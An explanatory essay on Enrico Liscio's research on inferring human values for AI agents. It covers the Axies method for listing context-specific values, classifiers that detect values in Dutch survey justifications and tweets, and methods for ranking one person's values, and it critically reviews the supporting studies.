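# Enrico Liscio's research on inferring human values for AI agents in society

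## What value inference is and why AI agents would need it

Value inference is finding out which values matter in a situation and how people rank them. The term comes from research on AI agents, software that acts with some independence on people's behalf. Enrico Liscio, an AI researcher, completed his doctorate at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in 2024 with a thesis on value inference, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*. He now works at VU Amsterdam, where he has a grant to develop chatbots that recognise a user's values during a conversation and adapt their answers, according to the university's *Veni Research Grant for AI Scientist Enrico Liscio* (2026).

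The opening chapter of the thesis builds on *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023), a short paper that Liscio wrote with seven co-authors from Delft and Barcelona. The paper sets out a procedure for value inference and lists the research problems it raises. It is a vision paper, written for the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference, and contains no experiments. So the evidence for each step has to come from other studies, several of them by Liscio and overlapping groups of colleagues.

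### Values, rankings and alignment

Liscio and colleagues define values as the abstract motivations that drive people's opinions and actions. Freedom and safety are two such values, and they came into conflict during the Covid-19 pandemic. Someone who cares about both may still have to decide which matters more when a government proposes a mask mandate. A person's value preferences are the relative importance they give to different values, and a value system is a set of values together with one person's ranking of them. This ranking can change with the situation, so someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order while a virus is spreading.

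The most widely used list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Its ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, universalism, which concerns the well-being of others, lies across from achievement, which concerns one's own success. The values are meant to apply across cultures and situations. Liscio and colleagues consider such lists too generic for practical decisions, and they object that experts drew them up without actively involving the people concerned.

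Value alignment is the problem of building AI agents whose behaviour fits human values. Liscio's thesis introduces it with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent agent with the goal of making paperclips uses up the planet's resources to make more. An aligned agent would understand that people want paperclips only if making them harms nobody. Hardly anyone would dispute that condition, but people disagree about mask mandates, where an engineer has to decide whose ranking of values the agent should follow.

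Liscio proposes that agents learn the value systems of the people concerned by interacting with them. He rejects loading a fixed value system into every agent in advance because it would probably reflect only a small group of powerful people, and because people's rankings of values vary with context. He gives no data for the first reason. VU Amsterdam's announcement includes a related case. Before the most recent Dutch elections, the country's data protection authority observed that widely used chatbots focused too much on the biggest parties and seldom mentioned the small ones. This bias favoured common opinions rather than the powerful, but it also left out some people's priorities.

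The 2023 paper places this in a sociotechnical system, a society or organisation in which people and AI agents act together under shared norms. Alignment then means both that each agent should choose actions that fit the value preferences of the people it serves, and that values should shape the norms that govern everyone in the system. Liscio's thesis gives examples of both. Francesca Mosca and Jose Such proposed an agent that protects privacy by using its users' value preferences to work out how to share data. Marc Serramia and colleagues used people's value preferences to select the set of norms that fits them best. Such work needs people's value preferences as an input, which value inference is meant to supply.

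### From behaviour to rankings

Liscio and colleagues start from behavioural data, meaning the choices people make and the justifications they give for them. A choice alone often doesn't reveal the value behind it. A vote to let visitors back into nursing homes during a pandemic could come from concern for lonely residents or from a general dislike of restrictions. One Dutch citizen who chose that option made their reason clear by writing, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona."

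That answer comes from a Participatory Value Evaluation, a type of survey that supplies much of the data in Liscio's thesis. Participants see a fixed set of policy options with information about their effects. They choose among these under constraints, such as a limited number of points to divide, and may then write a justification for each choice. The survey can therefore yield both kinds of behavioural data, choices and justifications, for the same person and decision. Liscio uses two such surveys, both held in the Netherlands in the spring of 2020. One asked citizens which Covid-19 restrictions the government should lift first. The other asked residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north, about future energy policy.

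Between these data and a ranking lie several tasks, which the 2023 paper and the 2024 thesis divide differently. Both count three steps.

| Task | 2023 paper | 2024 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the values relevant to a decision | Identification | Identification |
| Detecting those values in people's justifications | Part of estimation | Classification |
| Ranking the values for one person | Estimation | Estimation |
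| Combining many people's rankings | Aggregation | Outside the three steps |

Identification produces the list of values used in the later steps. For a debate on energy policy, the list might include landscape preservation, a context-specific value that is not among Schwartz's ten. Liscio's method for finding such values, called Axies, uses software to guide human annotators through a collection of written opinions. Estimation uses the finished list to work out how one person ranks those values. In 2023, Liscio and colleagues mentioned programs that detect values in text as one tool for estimation. By 2024, detecting values in text had become a separate step, called classification, and Liscio's experiments on it filled two chapters.

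The thesis moves aggregation, which Liscio and colleagues had described as the search for a societal consensus, to a late chapter entitled "Beyond Value Inference". The central question of the thesis is how an agent can infer *an individual's* value system, so the procedure ends with one person's ranking. That may be enough for a personal assistant, but setting norms for a whole society requires some way of combining rankings that disagree, so aggregation, the fourth task, remains as necessary for that purpose as it was in 2023.

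Dividing the work into steps lets researchers study each one separately, but mistakes in one step can affect the next. If a value is missing from the list, programs won't detect it in the text and nobody's ranking will include it. Liscio and colleagues call the influence of identification on the later steps largely unexplored. They also doubt that computation alone can infer values, since people are often unaware of their value preferences until they reflect on them or discuss them with others.

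### The case against simply asking

Psychologists already have an easier way to learn how people rank values: questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 57 items from −1 to 7 by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives. Researchers then subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings to show how important each value is relative to that person's other values. Liscio and colleagues argue, citing a single study, that such direct questions often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real-life behaviour.

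That study, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), compared what students said they would do in a moral dilemma with what students did in one. Participants first judged ten imaginary dilemmas like the trolley problem, where a person can save a group by sacrificing one bystander. One to two weeks later, 192 of the students came individually to a laboratory and found two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. A separate group of 83 students only read a description of this scene and said whether they would press the button.

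Among people who imagined the situation, 34% said they would not intervene to save the five mice, whereas 16% of those who faced it did not intervene. The earlier answers about trolleys predicted choices in the imagined mouse dilemma, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no association). The odds ratio for the real dilemma was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. The trolley answers did predict how much doubt and discomfort students felt about the real decision.

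Critics then pointed out that finding a significant association in one group but not in another does not show that the two associations differ, and a direct test found no significant difference. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point but replied that the study was too small for that test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They called their work "far from conclusive". The dispute does not affect the gap between 34% and 16%.

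The larger problem for the argument about questionnaires is that Bostyn and colleagues did not use a value questionnaire. They measured judgments about sacrificing one to save many, along with traits such as empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking. Their closest measure of values was a scale asking how important it was to participants to be generous, honest and the like, and it did not predict what participants did with the mice either. The experiment gives some reason to distrust answers about imagined situations, but it did not test whether people who rank security above stimulation on Schwartz's survey live accordingly.

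Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) ran a more direct test in *Values in Words*. They asked 767 people online to complete the Schwartz Value Survey and to spend at least six minutes writing each of two essays, one about the values that guided their lives and one about everything they had done in the past week. A program searched for words that tended to occur together and extracted 16 themes from the values essays and 27 from the behaviour essays. Scores on the Schwartz survey correlated with 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the themes from the values essays correlated with 14.

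This fits Liscio's preference for free text, and his thesis cites the study as showing that such text better predicts "real-world behavior". However, the study measured behaviour by what participants chose to write about their week. Boyd and colleagues also counted any correlation that explained at least 1% of the variation between people, which gave the essays' sixteen themes more chances to qualify than the survey's ten values. Part of the essays' advantage may come from comparing two pieces of writing by the same person. The same pattern appeared in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, but there the words for values and behaviour came from the same posts, although the researchers removed words that counted towards both.

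Some evidence also supports questionnaires. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) used a questionnaire for a later, 19-value version of Schwartz's list and identified everyday behaviours characteristic of its values. They relied on people's own reports of what they did, which probably makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is, because people like to appear consistent. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* cites earlier work in which measured values matched self-reported behaviour more closely than actual behaviour or behaviour reported by others.

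The objection to questionnaires is plausible but weaker than the 2023 paper makes it sound, and some of it applies to Liscio's own data. A Participatory Value Evaluation is also a survey, and dividing points among energy policies does not show how someone would act if they lived beside a wind turbine. There are still good reasons to prefer it for policy questions, because it asks about a concrete decision that a government is about to take and lets people explain their answers in their own words.

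### From inferred values to norms

Even an agent that has correctly inferred how a person ranks their values needs a way to turn a ranking such as "safety above freedom" into a decision, and a society needs a way to turn many such rankings into rules. Liscio and colleagues call this the operationalisation of values and leave how it interacts with inference to future work. They expect each to influence the other, and give the example of checking whether existing norms match the values people are found to hold.

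Pradeep Murukannaiah, who co-authored the 2023 paper and co-supervised Liscio's thesis, later returned to this link with a different group. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) treat values as motives that come from within a person and norms as expectations that come from outside. A system is in value-norm equilibrium when the two align, so that people and their agents can follow the norms without acting against their values. Signs of misalignment include a strict mask rule that most passengers ignore and a vaccination requirement that remains after the pandemic. Ajmeri and colleagues think that near-equilibrium can be enough and that some disobedience may be desirable.

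They propose two ways to correct misalignment between values and norms. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules. In value reflection, the people involved reconsider their rankings or become aware of preferences they had not noticed, with their agents prompting them when no course of action satisfies both values and norms. Like the 2023 paper, this is a research agenda without experiments, and it presents six open problems. Values and norms lack a common representation, because norms are usually explicit rules while values have to be inferred from behaviour. Nobody has a good measure of misalignment, and a high rate of compliance is not enough, since people may comply out of conviction or out of fear of punishment. It is also unknown how much misalignment makes norms collapse or values shift, or how fast either can change without destabilising the system. The last two problems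 are how to build the revision and reflection processes.

Ajmeri and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as covering one part of this problem, but their 2026 proposal gives the inferred ranking a second use through value reflection. For Liscio and colleagues, reflection mainly helps people discover and correct their value systems. Ajmeri and colleagues also see it as a way to steer the system, and their abstract explicitly mentions "influencing the values of its member actors". They argue that an organisation whose members never reconsider anything would have to keep adjusting its norms to passing or idiosyncratic demands. They want the process to be transparent and to respect autonomy and pluralism, but they do not explain how an agent, or anyone checking on it, would tell whether a person had reconsidered or just given in.

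## Finding the values that matter in a context

Suppose a municipality wants to know what its residents care about before it settles its energy policy. It could use Schwartz's list and ask whether security matters more to them than self-direction, or it could ask whether landscape preservation matters more than energy independence. In *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah (2022) expect laypeople to find the second question easier to answer and policy makers to learn more from it. A resident who puts security first may be thinking of power cuts, energy bills or foreign suppliers, each of which points to a different policy, while a preference for preserving the landscape is clearly relevant to decisions about wind turbines. The argument is sensible, but the experiments did not put either question to residents, so it remains an expectation.

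A context-specific value has to be relevant to the context and be defined to fit it. Liscio gives the example of sharing information on social media, where privacy is relevant and physical health usually isn't. Privacy can mean being left alone or controlling what others do with one's information, and only the second meaning fits this context. The drawback is that every new context needs a new list of values. The Axies method is meant to make compiling these lists manageable.

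### How Axies works

People find it hard to think about values in the abstract, so *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) had a small group of annotators read opinions one at a time and note the values behind each. The opinions come from a corpus about a single context. The result is a list of values, each with a name, some keywords and a defining goal, which describes what a person who holds the value wants in that context.

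In the first phase, exploration, each annotator works alone. A large corpus would take far too long to read, so software chooses the order. It uses Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers, with similar vectors for texts of similar meaning. A value gets a vector too. The software adds the vector of its name, n, to the vectors of its keywords, k, and scales the sum to length one:

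M(v) = (M(n) + Σ M(k)) / ‖M(n) + Σ M(k)‖

The software can now measure how far any opinion lies from any other opinion or value, using the angle between their vectors. For each unread opinion *o* it stores a number, d(o), which starts at infinity. After an annotator has read an opinion and edited their list, the software replaces d(o) with the smallest of three quantities:

- the old d(o)
- the distance from *o* to the opinion just shown
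- the distance from *o* to the nearest value just added or changed

The software then shows the opinion with the largest d(o). Once an annotator has read about lonely nursing-home residents and noted "mental health", similar complaints rank lower, and a text about bankrupt restaurants may come up next. The software considers only the values that this annotator has noted, but it considers the opinions shown to everyone in the group, so the annotators read different parts of the corpus.

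When an annotator adds a value, the software suggests five related words as keywords. Annotators stop when several new opinions in a row have not changed their list of values, and a chart of their recent actions helps them judge when they have reached that point. They can also retrieve opinions close to a value they have not yet formulated well.

In the second phase, consolidation, the group merges its lists. Forty values form 780 pairs, which is too many to discuss, so the software presents the most similar pair first. Similar values are the most likely to be merged, and each merger shortens the list. The annotators who noted the two values explain them, and the group then merges them, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them unchanged. Finally, the annotators check the list against Schwartz's criteria for a value, except his requirement that values transcend contexts,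 and write the defining goals.

The software chooses the order in which people read opinions, suggests keywords and picks pairs of values to compare. People decide whether an opinion expresses a value, what to call that value, whether two values are the same and when to stop. Liscio intends this division because he thinks humans should judge what is relevant.

### What the two groups produced

The study involved six annotators, two raters with a policy background and 72 online crowd workers. The annotators, all researchers working on values, formed two groups of three, each with one member from technology and policy and two from computer science. Both groups applied Axies to justifications from the two Dutch surveys, 59,461 about Covid-19 measures and 3,221 about energy. Since some annotators did not read Dutch, they worked from machine translations.

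Each annotator spent about 70 minutes exploring a corpus. Even at ten seconds per opinion, three annotators would read only about 2% of the Covid corpus in that time, so their lists of values depend heavily on how well the software selects opinions for them to read. The annotators also differed in how finely they divided the subject. For energy, one noted six values and another nineteen.

| Corpus | Group | Values before merging | Values after merging | Merging time | Part of the final list |
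|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid | 1 | 35 | 11 | 105 min | Economic prosperity, nuclear family, enjoyment, feasibility |
| Covid | 2 | 32 | 9 | 115 min | Economic security, belonging to a group, pleasure, acceptance of misbehaviour |
| Energy | 1 | 40 | 14 | 110 min | Landscape preservation, energy independence, sustainability, distrust |
| Energy | 2 | 37 | 13 | 120 min | Nature and landscape, technical reliability, free market economy, inevitability |

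Many entries are about the decision at hand. The keywords for landscape preservation include "Billiard towel with holes", which looks like a literal translation of a Dutch complaint about a spoiled view. Other entries hardly fit the definition of a value as a motivation. For example, "Acceptance of misbehaviour" means accepting that some people will ignore the measures, which is closer to a prediction about other people than something a person strives for.

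Liscio expected the two groups' lists to be consistent but not identical. To compare them, he had crowd workers label the same 100 opinions per corpus with the values from each list. He measured the overlap between two values as the number of opinions given both labels divided by the number given either. Every value in one list overlapped with at least one value in the other, and Liscio concludes that neither group found anything the other had missed entirely. This is a weak test, since a single shared opinion counts as overlap, and he acknowledges that he could not test consistency statistically.

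The energy lists differ in ways that would matter to a municipality. Only the first group listed energy independence, one of the two values in the opening example. The second group didn't list sustainability either, although the survey was about renewable energy. The first group recorded distrust of government and large companies, while the second recorded a belief that free markets serve everyone best. Both attitudes may well exist among the residents, but later rankings based on either list would include only one of them.

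### The comparison with Schwartz's list

To test whether the lists suited their contexts, Liscio asked the two policy raters to score all 57 values, including Schwartz's ten, from 1 to 5. The raters had to imagine being policy makers and say whether knowing citizens' preferences about a value would help them decide. They did not know which list each value came from.

The Axies values scored higher than Schwartz's in both contexts, with a Cliff's delta of 0.66 for Covid and 0.92 for energy. Cliff's delta compares every Axies value with every Schwartz value, and equals the share of pairs in which the Axies value scored higher minus the share in which the Schwartz value did. It runs from −1 to 1, and Liscio counts anything from 0.474 as large. He attributes the smaller difference for Covid to the breadth of the pandemic, which affected so much of life that raters still found general values informative,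 whereas energy policy is narrower. If he is right, a context-specific list is most worth the effort for narrow decisions.

In the thesis, Liscio calls the raters "policy experts", but they were graduate students who knew the two surveys from earlier projects. They were not told where each value came from, but a name like "energy independence" probably gave it away. The ratings of individual values also look unstable. In the thesis, four Axies values scored below 3 for their own context: control, representation, technological innovation and equal opportunities. In the 2021 version of the study, which did not include Schwartz's list, Liscio and colleagues reported two such values, care and representation. The Covid and energy lists differed greatly in both versions, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

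The crowd workers rated how clear each value was, also from 1 to 5. Schwartz's list averaged 4.58, against 3.95 and 4.29 for the two energy lists, a large difference (Cliff's delta 0.74). The Covid lists, at 4.47 and 4.34, did not differ significantly from Schwartz's. Liscio points out that Schwartz's list has had years of refinement and that the energy values are specialised. Still, the result casts some doubt on the expectation that laypeople would find it easier to choose between energy values, though the study measured only how clear the values were.

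Crowd workers applied the Axies values to the 100 sample opinions significantly more often than Schwartz's values in both contexts. Longer lists cannot fully explain this, because the second group's Covid list had only nine values and received 172 labels, while Schwartz's ten values received 113. Workers also agreed with each other more about the Axies values. Liscio measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Landscape preservation and economic security both reached 0.63. The highest score for any Schwartz value was 0.23, for power in the energy context.

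Agreement was still low for every list. On the scale Liscio uses, it was "poor" for 26 of the 47 Axies values and for 18 of the 20 results for Schwartz's values (ten in each context). Both groups listed autonomy for Covid, but agreement on it was −0.07 in one list and 0.01 in the other, so workers had no shared idea of when an opinion expressed it. Concrete values such as the landscape seem to gain most from a context-specific definition. The sample opinions also came from the same corpora as the lists, so it is unclear how well a list would fit opinions from a later survey.

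Liscio also names limits in the sample. The annotators and policy raters were all highly educated, aged 20 to 35, living in the Netherlands and already familiar with values, and most of the crowd workers lived in Europe. A different group of annotators might notice other things in the same opinions, which is more likely given that even two such similar groups matched only loosely.

A larger gap is that nobody ran Axies without its AI, for instance by showing annotators opinions in random order. Liscio and colleagues suggested such a comparison in 2021, and the thesis still lists it as future work in 2024. The farthest-first rule should help annotators see a wider range of opinions, but it may also favour odd or badly translated ones, since those lie far from the rest. The study supports lists made by careful readers of citizens' opinions over Schwartz's list for these two decisions, but it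 gives no evidence that the software made those lists better or quicker to produce.

### Lists drawn up with language models

Newer research uses language models for much of the work that annotators do in Axies. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from an older method in which psychologists collect words for values from dictionaries, remove synonyms and have people rate themselves on the rest. The paper uses language models to compile the words instead, partly because the older method takes a lot of manual work and adapts badly to changing values and specific contexts.

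The resulting lists can be very long. *Values in the Wild* (2025) found 2,483 distinct human values and 3,307 AI values in real conversations with language models. It arranges the AI values in a hierarchy, with broad domains at the top and context-specific values lower down. All of Schwartz's values seem to have an equivalent in this hierarchy, whereas only a few had a clear counterpart in the Axies lists. One would expect this difference if a broad collection of conversations covers much more of life than an energy survey does.

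No municipality could ask residents to rank thousands of values, so someone has to condense them. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which concerns everyday dilemmas, software grouped 2,288 values into 175 clusters, then 33, then 4, and the language model GPT-4o named the clusters. Two of the researchers checked the grouping by assigning a fifth of the original values to the four top categories. This tests whether the values were sorted sensibly, but not whether they were the right values to include. The four categories are also again as general as Schwartz's list. A useful next experiment would be to give the energy corpus to a current language model and compare its list with those of the two groups.

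### Context, voices and updates

Axies takes the context as given, but Liscio calls defining it a significant challenge in its own right. The Covid corpus holds the opinions of Dutch residents in general, and he warns that the resulting values may not be adequate for healthcare providers, whom he treats as a separate context. The survey's designers also shape the list of values, because residents justify their choices among options they did not write. Concerns that none of the options address have little chance of entering the corpus, as do the views of participants who skip the optional justification.

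Liscio and colleagues conceded in 2023 that Axies involves stakeholders "only passively", while a small group of experts identifies the values. This weakness is close to the one they objected to in Schwartz's list. They want a representative set of stakeholders to participate actively. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) likewise argues for treating stakeholders as decision-makers, not just sources of data.

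Two recent projects show how people could be involved more actively. For *LKValues* (2026), a test of how well language models apply Sri Lankan societal values, researchers kept a candidate value only if a majority of surveyed Sri Lankans endorsed it. A similar vote on the energy lists would have given residents a say, but it might have removed a value that matters greatly to the few who live beside a turbine. *LKValues* acknowledges that disagreements between subgroups may remain. The City of Amsterdam relied more on insiders when it chose criteria for judging language models for government use. According to *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an advisory board of internal experts scored ten predefined criteria and wrote down what each value meant in practice, and a survey of chatbot users added a second view. Inclusion ranked first, and six of the seven board members gave it the top score.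 The board knew the work the models would do, but it included no citizens from outside the organisation.

A list of values can also become outdated. The Covid justifications date from eight days in the spring of 2020, before any vaccine was available, and a list based on them may not suit a later debate about compulsory vaccination. Ajmeri and colleagues expect value preferences to shift as people join or leave a system, and norms to shift with technology, the economy and new regulations. These changes could also make new values relevant. Liscio and colleagues call for lists to change over time but don't give a rule for when to revise them. One option is to reuse the stopping rule from Axies by showing annotators a batch of recent opinions and revising the list if they keep needing to add values. However, rankings made with the old list would no longer be directly comparable with those made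 with the new one.

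## Detecting values in text and ranking them for one person

After listing the values, the next task is to identify which ones each written answer expresses. People can do this by hand for a few thousand justifications, but the Covid-19 survey collected almost 60,000. Value classification uses a program instead. The main difficulty is that people express the same value differently depending on the topic. Safety, for example, involves seat belts and speed limits in traffic but masks and distancing in a pandemic. A program trained on one debate may therefore miss the same value in another.

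### Classifying values across topics

Liscio studied this problem using the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and MeToo. Annotators labelled the tweets using Moral Foundations Theory, which explains moral judgment through a few basic concerns, each with a virtue and a vice. The pairs are care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Because this is a general list of values, like Schwartz's, the experiments show how people express the same values in different words depending on the topic, but do not test context-specific values.

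In 2022 Liscio, three co-authors from Delft and Pradeep Murukannaiah trained BERT, an early language model, on different mixtures of topics. They measured the results with the F1-score, which is high only if a program finds most of the true labels and adds few false ones. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the seven topics. The first figure in each cell gives common labels more weight, and the second counts all labels equally.

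| Training data | Score on the new topic | Score on the six other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Six other topics | 64.8 / 45.1 | 73.4 / 66.1 |
| New topic only | 73.1 / 46.7 | 53.3 / 30.7 |
| Six topics, then the new one | 74.2 / 54.2 | 66.2 / 54.9 |
| All seven together | 73.5 / 53.3 | 73.3 / 66.2 |
| None (every tweet labelled non-moral) | 46.0 / 5.6 | 45.9 / 5.9 |

Some of what BERT learned carried over to a topic it had not seen. A classifier trained on six topics and a tenth of the data from a new one did as well as a classifier trained only on nine tenths of the new topic's data. But the extra training lowered the score on the original six topics, by about 4 points when it used a tenth of the new data and from 73.4 to 66.2 when it used nine tenths. Average scores can also hide poor performance. On hate speech, where nearly all tweets carried the non-moral label, a classifier trained on that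 topic scored 92.2, the same as if it had labelled every tweet non-moral.

Liscio adds that for more than half of the classifier's mistakes, at least one annotator agreed with the classifier. A label counts as correct in the corpus only if at least half the annotators chose it, so some of these mistakes are minority readings. But a lone annotator can also be wrong, so this agreement doesn't show that the classifier was right.

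A 2023 follow-up introduced Tomea, a method for examining what the classifiers had learned. Tomea compares a classifier's predictions with and without each word to measure how much the word pushes the classifier towards a value. It adds up these effects over all tweets on a topic, then compares the results for words that appear in both of two topics. "Treason" counted heavily towards betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets (24.6) but little in the All Lives Matter tweets (2.6). For subversion, the influential words were "overthrow" and "mayhem" in All Lives Matter, and "encourage" and "defiance" in Black Lives Matter.

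To check the distances, 159 crowd workers looked at the ten highest-weighted words for a value in each of three topics and judged which two topics were closest. Their answers correlated with Tomea's at 0.4 overall, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. Since the workers saw only Tomea's own word lists, the check tests the distance measure, not whether the lists reflect how people talk. Classifiers also tended to score worse on topics farther from the one they were trained on, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and score. Users could therefore treat a large distance as a sign that a classifier is about to fail, but the relationship reversed for the Baltimore protests and hate speech, the two topics to which classifiers transferred worst. Liscio attributes the reversal to the small number of value-laden tweets in both.

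### Detection with newer language models

Current language models can look for values by following written instructions, without training on labelled examples. Whether they do it better than a trained classifier depends heavily on what counts as a correct answer. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, July 2025) compared several models with a trained classifier, a newer relative of BERT, on the same tweet corpus. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 68% of the tweets about loyalty, and the classifier missed 27%. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, August 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 20% of the loyalty tweets, while human annotators missed 47% on average.

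The July study counted a tweet as expressing loyalty if at least one annotator said it did. The August study estimated how reliable each annotator was and used those estimates to find the most probable label. Across three collections of texts, the language models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators under the August method. They missed far fewer values than people did (19% against 53%) but detected values that weren't there somewhat more often (16% against 10%).

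Even the July study found that the classifier's lead depended on how closely the text resembled its training data. On fairness, it scored 78 after training on tweets but 63 after training on Reddit comments, below Claude Sonnet 4's 67. Language models are therefore attractive for a municipality with no labelled data of its own.

But the models' greater sensitivity can lead them to find too much moral language. One forum comment urged someone to call the police about a stolen cat. No annotator found moral language in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority, the last because of the appeal to the police. An independent expert agreed with the models on most of the disputed posts that Skorski and Landowska selected. However, nobody asked the people who wrote the posts, and value inference is meant to identify the writer's values.

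Results on Schwartz's values are similarly mixed. *MoVa* (2025) found that instructions developed for Moral Foundations Theory also worked well for Schwartz's list. In *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026), which used 20 values, Claude Opus 4.5 reached an F1-score of 55 and GPT-5.2 reached 51. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) cites evaluations in which language models were competitive overall, but their performance varied more from value to value than that of specialised classifiers. A detector built on GPT-4.1 for *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62, while two annotators agreed with each other at 0.75 on which values were present. The detector records whether a text argues for or against a value, a distinction missing from the energy survey's labels.

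*Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, including Liscio, 2025) is the study closest to Liscio's own purpose, and its results are the least encouraging. Five people labelled 50 justifications from the energy survey with 20 Schwartz categories. Their agreement on values was 0.014, barely above chance, although they agreed fairly well about each text's topic (0.51). The researchers therefore used a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict each person's value labels separately. It scored 22 on average without information about the person, and between 29 and 44 when also given that person's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the text and of nine similar ones.

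A stronger model would probably score higher, but no model can match a single correct label if readers disagree on what it is. Context-specific values may be easier to detect. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2025) trained a Dutch relative of BERT to detect five values specific to the energy survey, and it scored 64.

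### Why justifications override choices

Knowing which values a person mentions does not show how that person ranks them. Inverse reinforcement learning is an established way to infer what people want. An algorithm takes a person's behaviour, assumes it is optimal, and searches for goals that would make it so. But people make mistakes, and Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a person prefers and how rational that person is. Suppose a resident gives every point to leaving energy policy to the market. The resident may care most about low costs and have chosen well, or care most about the landscape and wrongly expect the market to protect it. The points are the same in both cases, so an observer needs an assumption about how the resident thinks to tell them apart.

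Liscio and colleagues take their account of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". To value something is, in part, to treat it as a reason when deciding about matters that affect it. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a person named Alice. If she values online privacy, she should bring it up when she discusses social media with friends, and if it never plays a part in her deliberations, she probably does not value it. The researchers conclude that if a choice is based on a person's values, those values should appear in the justification. When choices and justifications point to different rankings, they give priority to the justifications.

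This last step goes further than Scheffler's view. Alice can consider privacy without ranking it above every value she doesn't mention. Siebert and colleagues themselves acknowledge that she may put social recognition first when she posts a photo of her conference talk. If she wrote only about privacy, a rule that favours justifications would miss that priority. People may also leave out a value because it seems too obvious to mention or because they have little time to write.

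A more basic challenge comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that moral choices come from quick intuitions and that reasoning mostly follows afterwards. If he is right, people may justify a choice with reasons that did not lead them to it. Liscio and colleagues reply that they are not modelling how individuals make moral decisions. They treat valuing as deliberation because they want to support public participation and make its results legitimate. This is a fair answer for a municipality that wants reasons its residents would defend in public. It is less satisfactory for a personal assistant meant to learn its user's values in the usual sense of the motives behind their actions.

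### Five ways to compute a ranking

The researchers tested these ideas on the energy survey from Súdwest-Fryslân. Its 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 justifications in total. Four annotators listed 18 values from these texts and marked where each occurred. The experiments use five of the most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone taking charge), cooperation and self-determination.

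To infer values from points, the researchers use a value-option matrix, a table with a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it isn't. Everyone starts with the same matrix, which has a 1 wherever a value appeared in at least 20 justifications for an option.

| Value | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Residents act themselves | 3. Market decides | 4. A few large sites | 5. Energy storage | 6. Major supplier |
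|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A value's score is the sum of the points that a participant gave to the options it is relevant to. In matrix form, with VO for the matrix, C for the participant's points written as a column, and U for the resulting scores:

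U = VO × C

Liscio and colleagues compare five methods:

- **C** uses choices alone. It computes U from the starting matrix and ranks the values by score.
- **M** uses justifications alone. It counts how often the participant names each value.
- **TB** starts from the ranking by choices and breaks a tie if the participant names one of the tied values and not the other.
- **MC** looks for justifications that name a low-ranked value. For that option, it changes the 1s of higher-ranked, unmentioned values to 0s and computes the scores again.
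- **MO** compares justifications for different options. If someone supports option 1 because of leadership and option 2 because of self-determination, it removes self-determination from option 1 and leadership from option 2.

A combined method applies MO, then MC, then TB.

If a participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, leadership scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, because it is relevant to the first three options. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape rank above it. If the participant justifies only option 3, and that justification names leadership, method MC removes cost-effectiveness and cooperation from option 3, so each loses 30 points. Nature and landscape already had a 0 for that option, so its score does not change.

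| Value | Score from choices alone | Score after MC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

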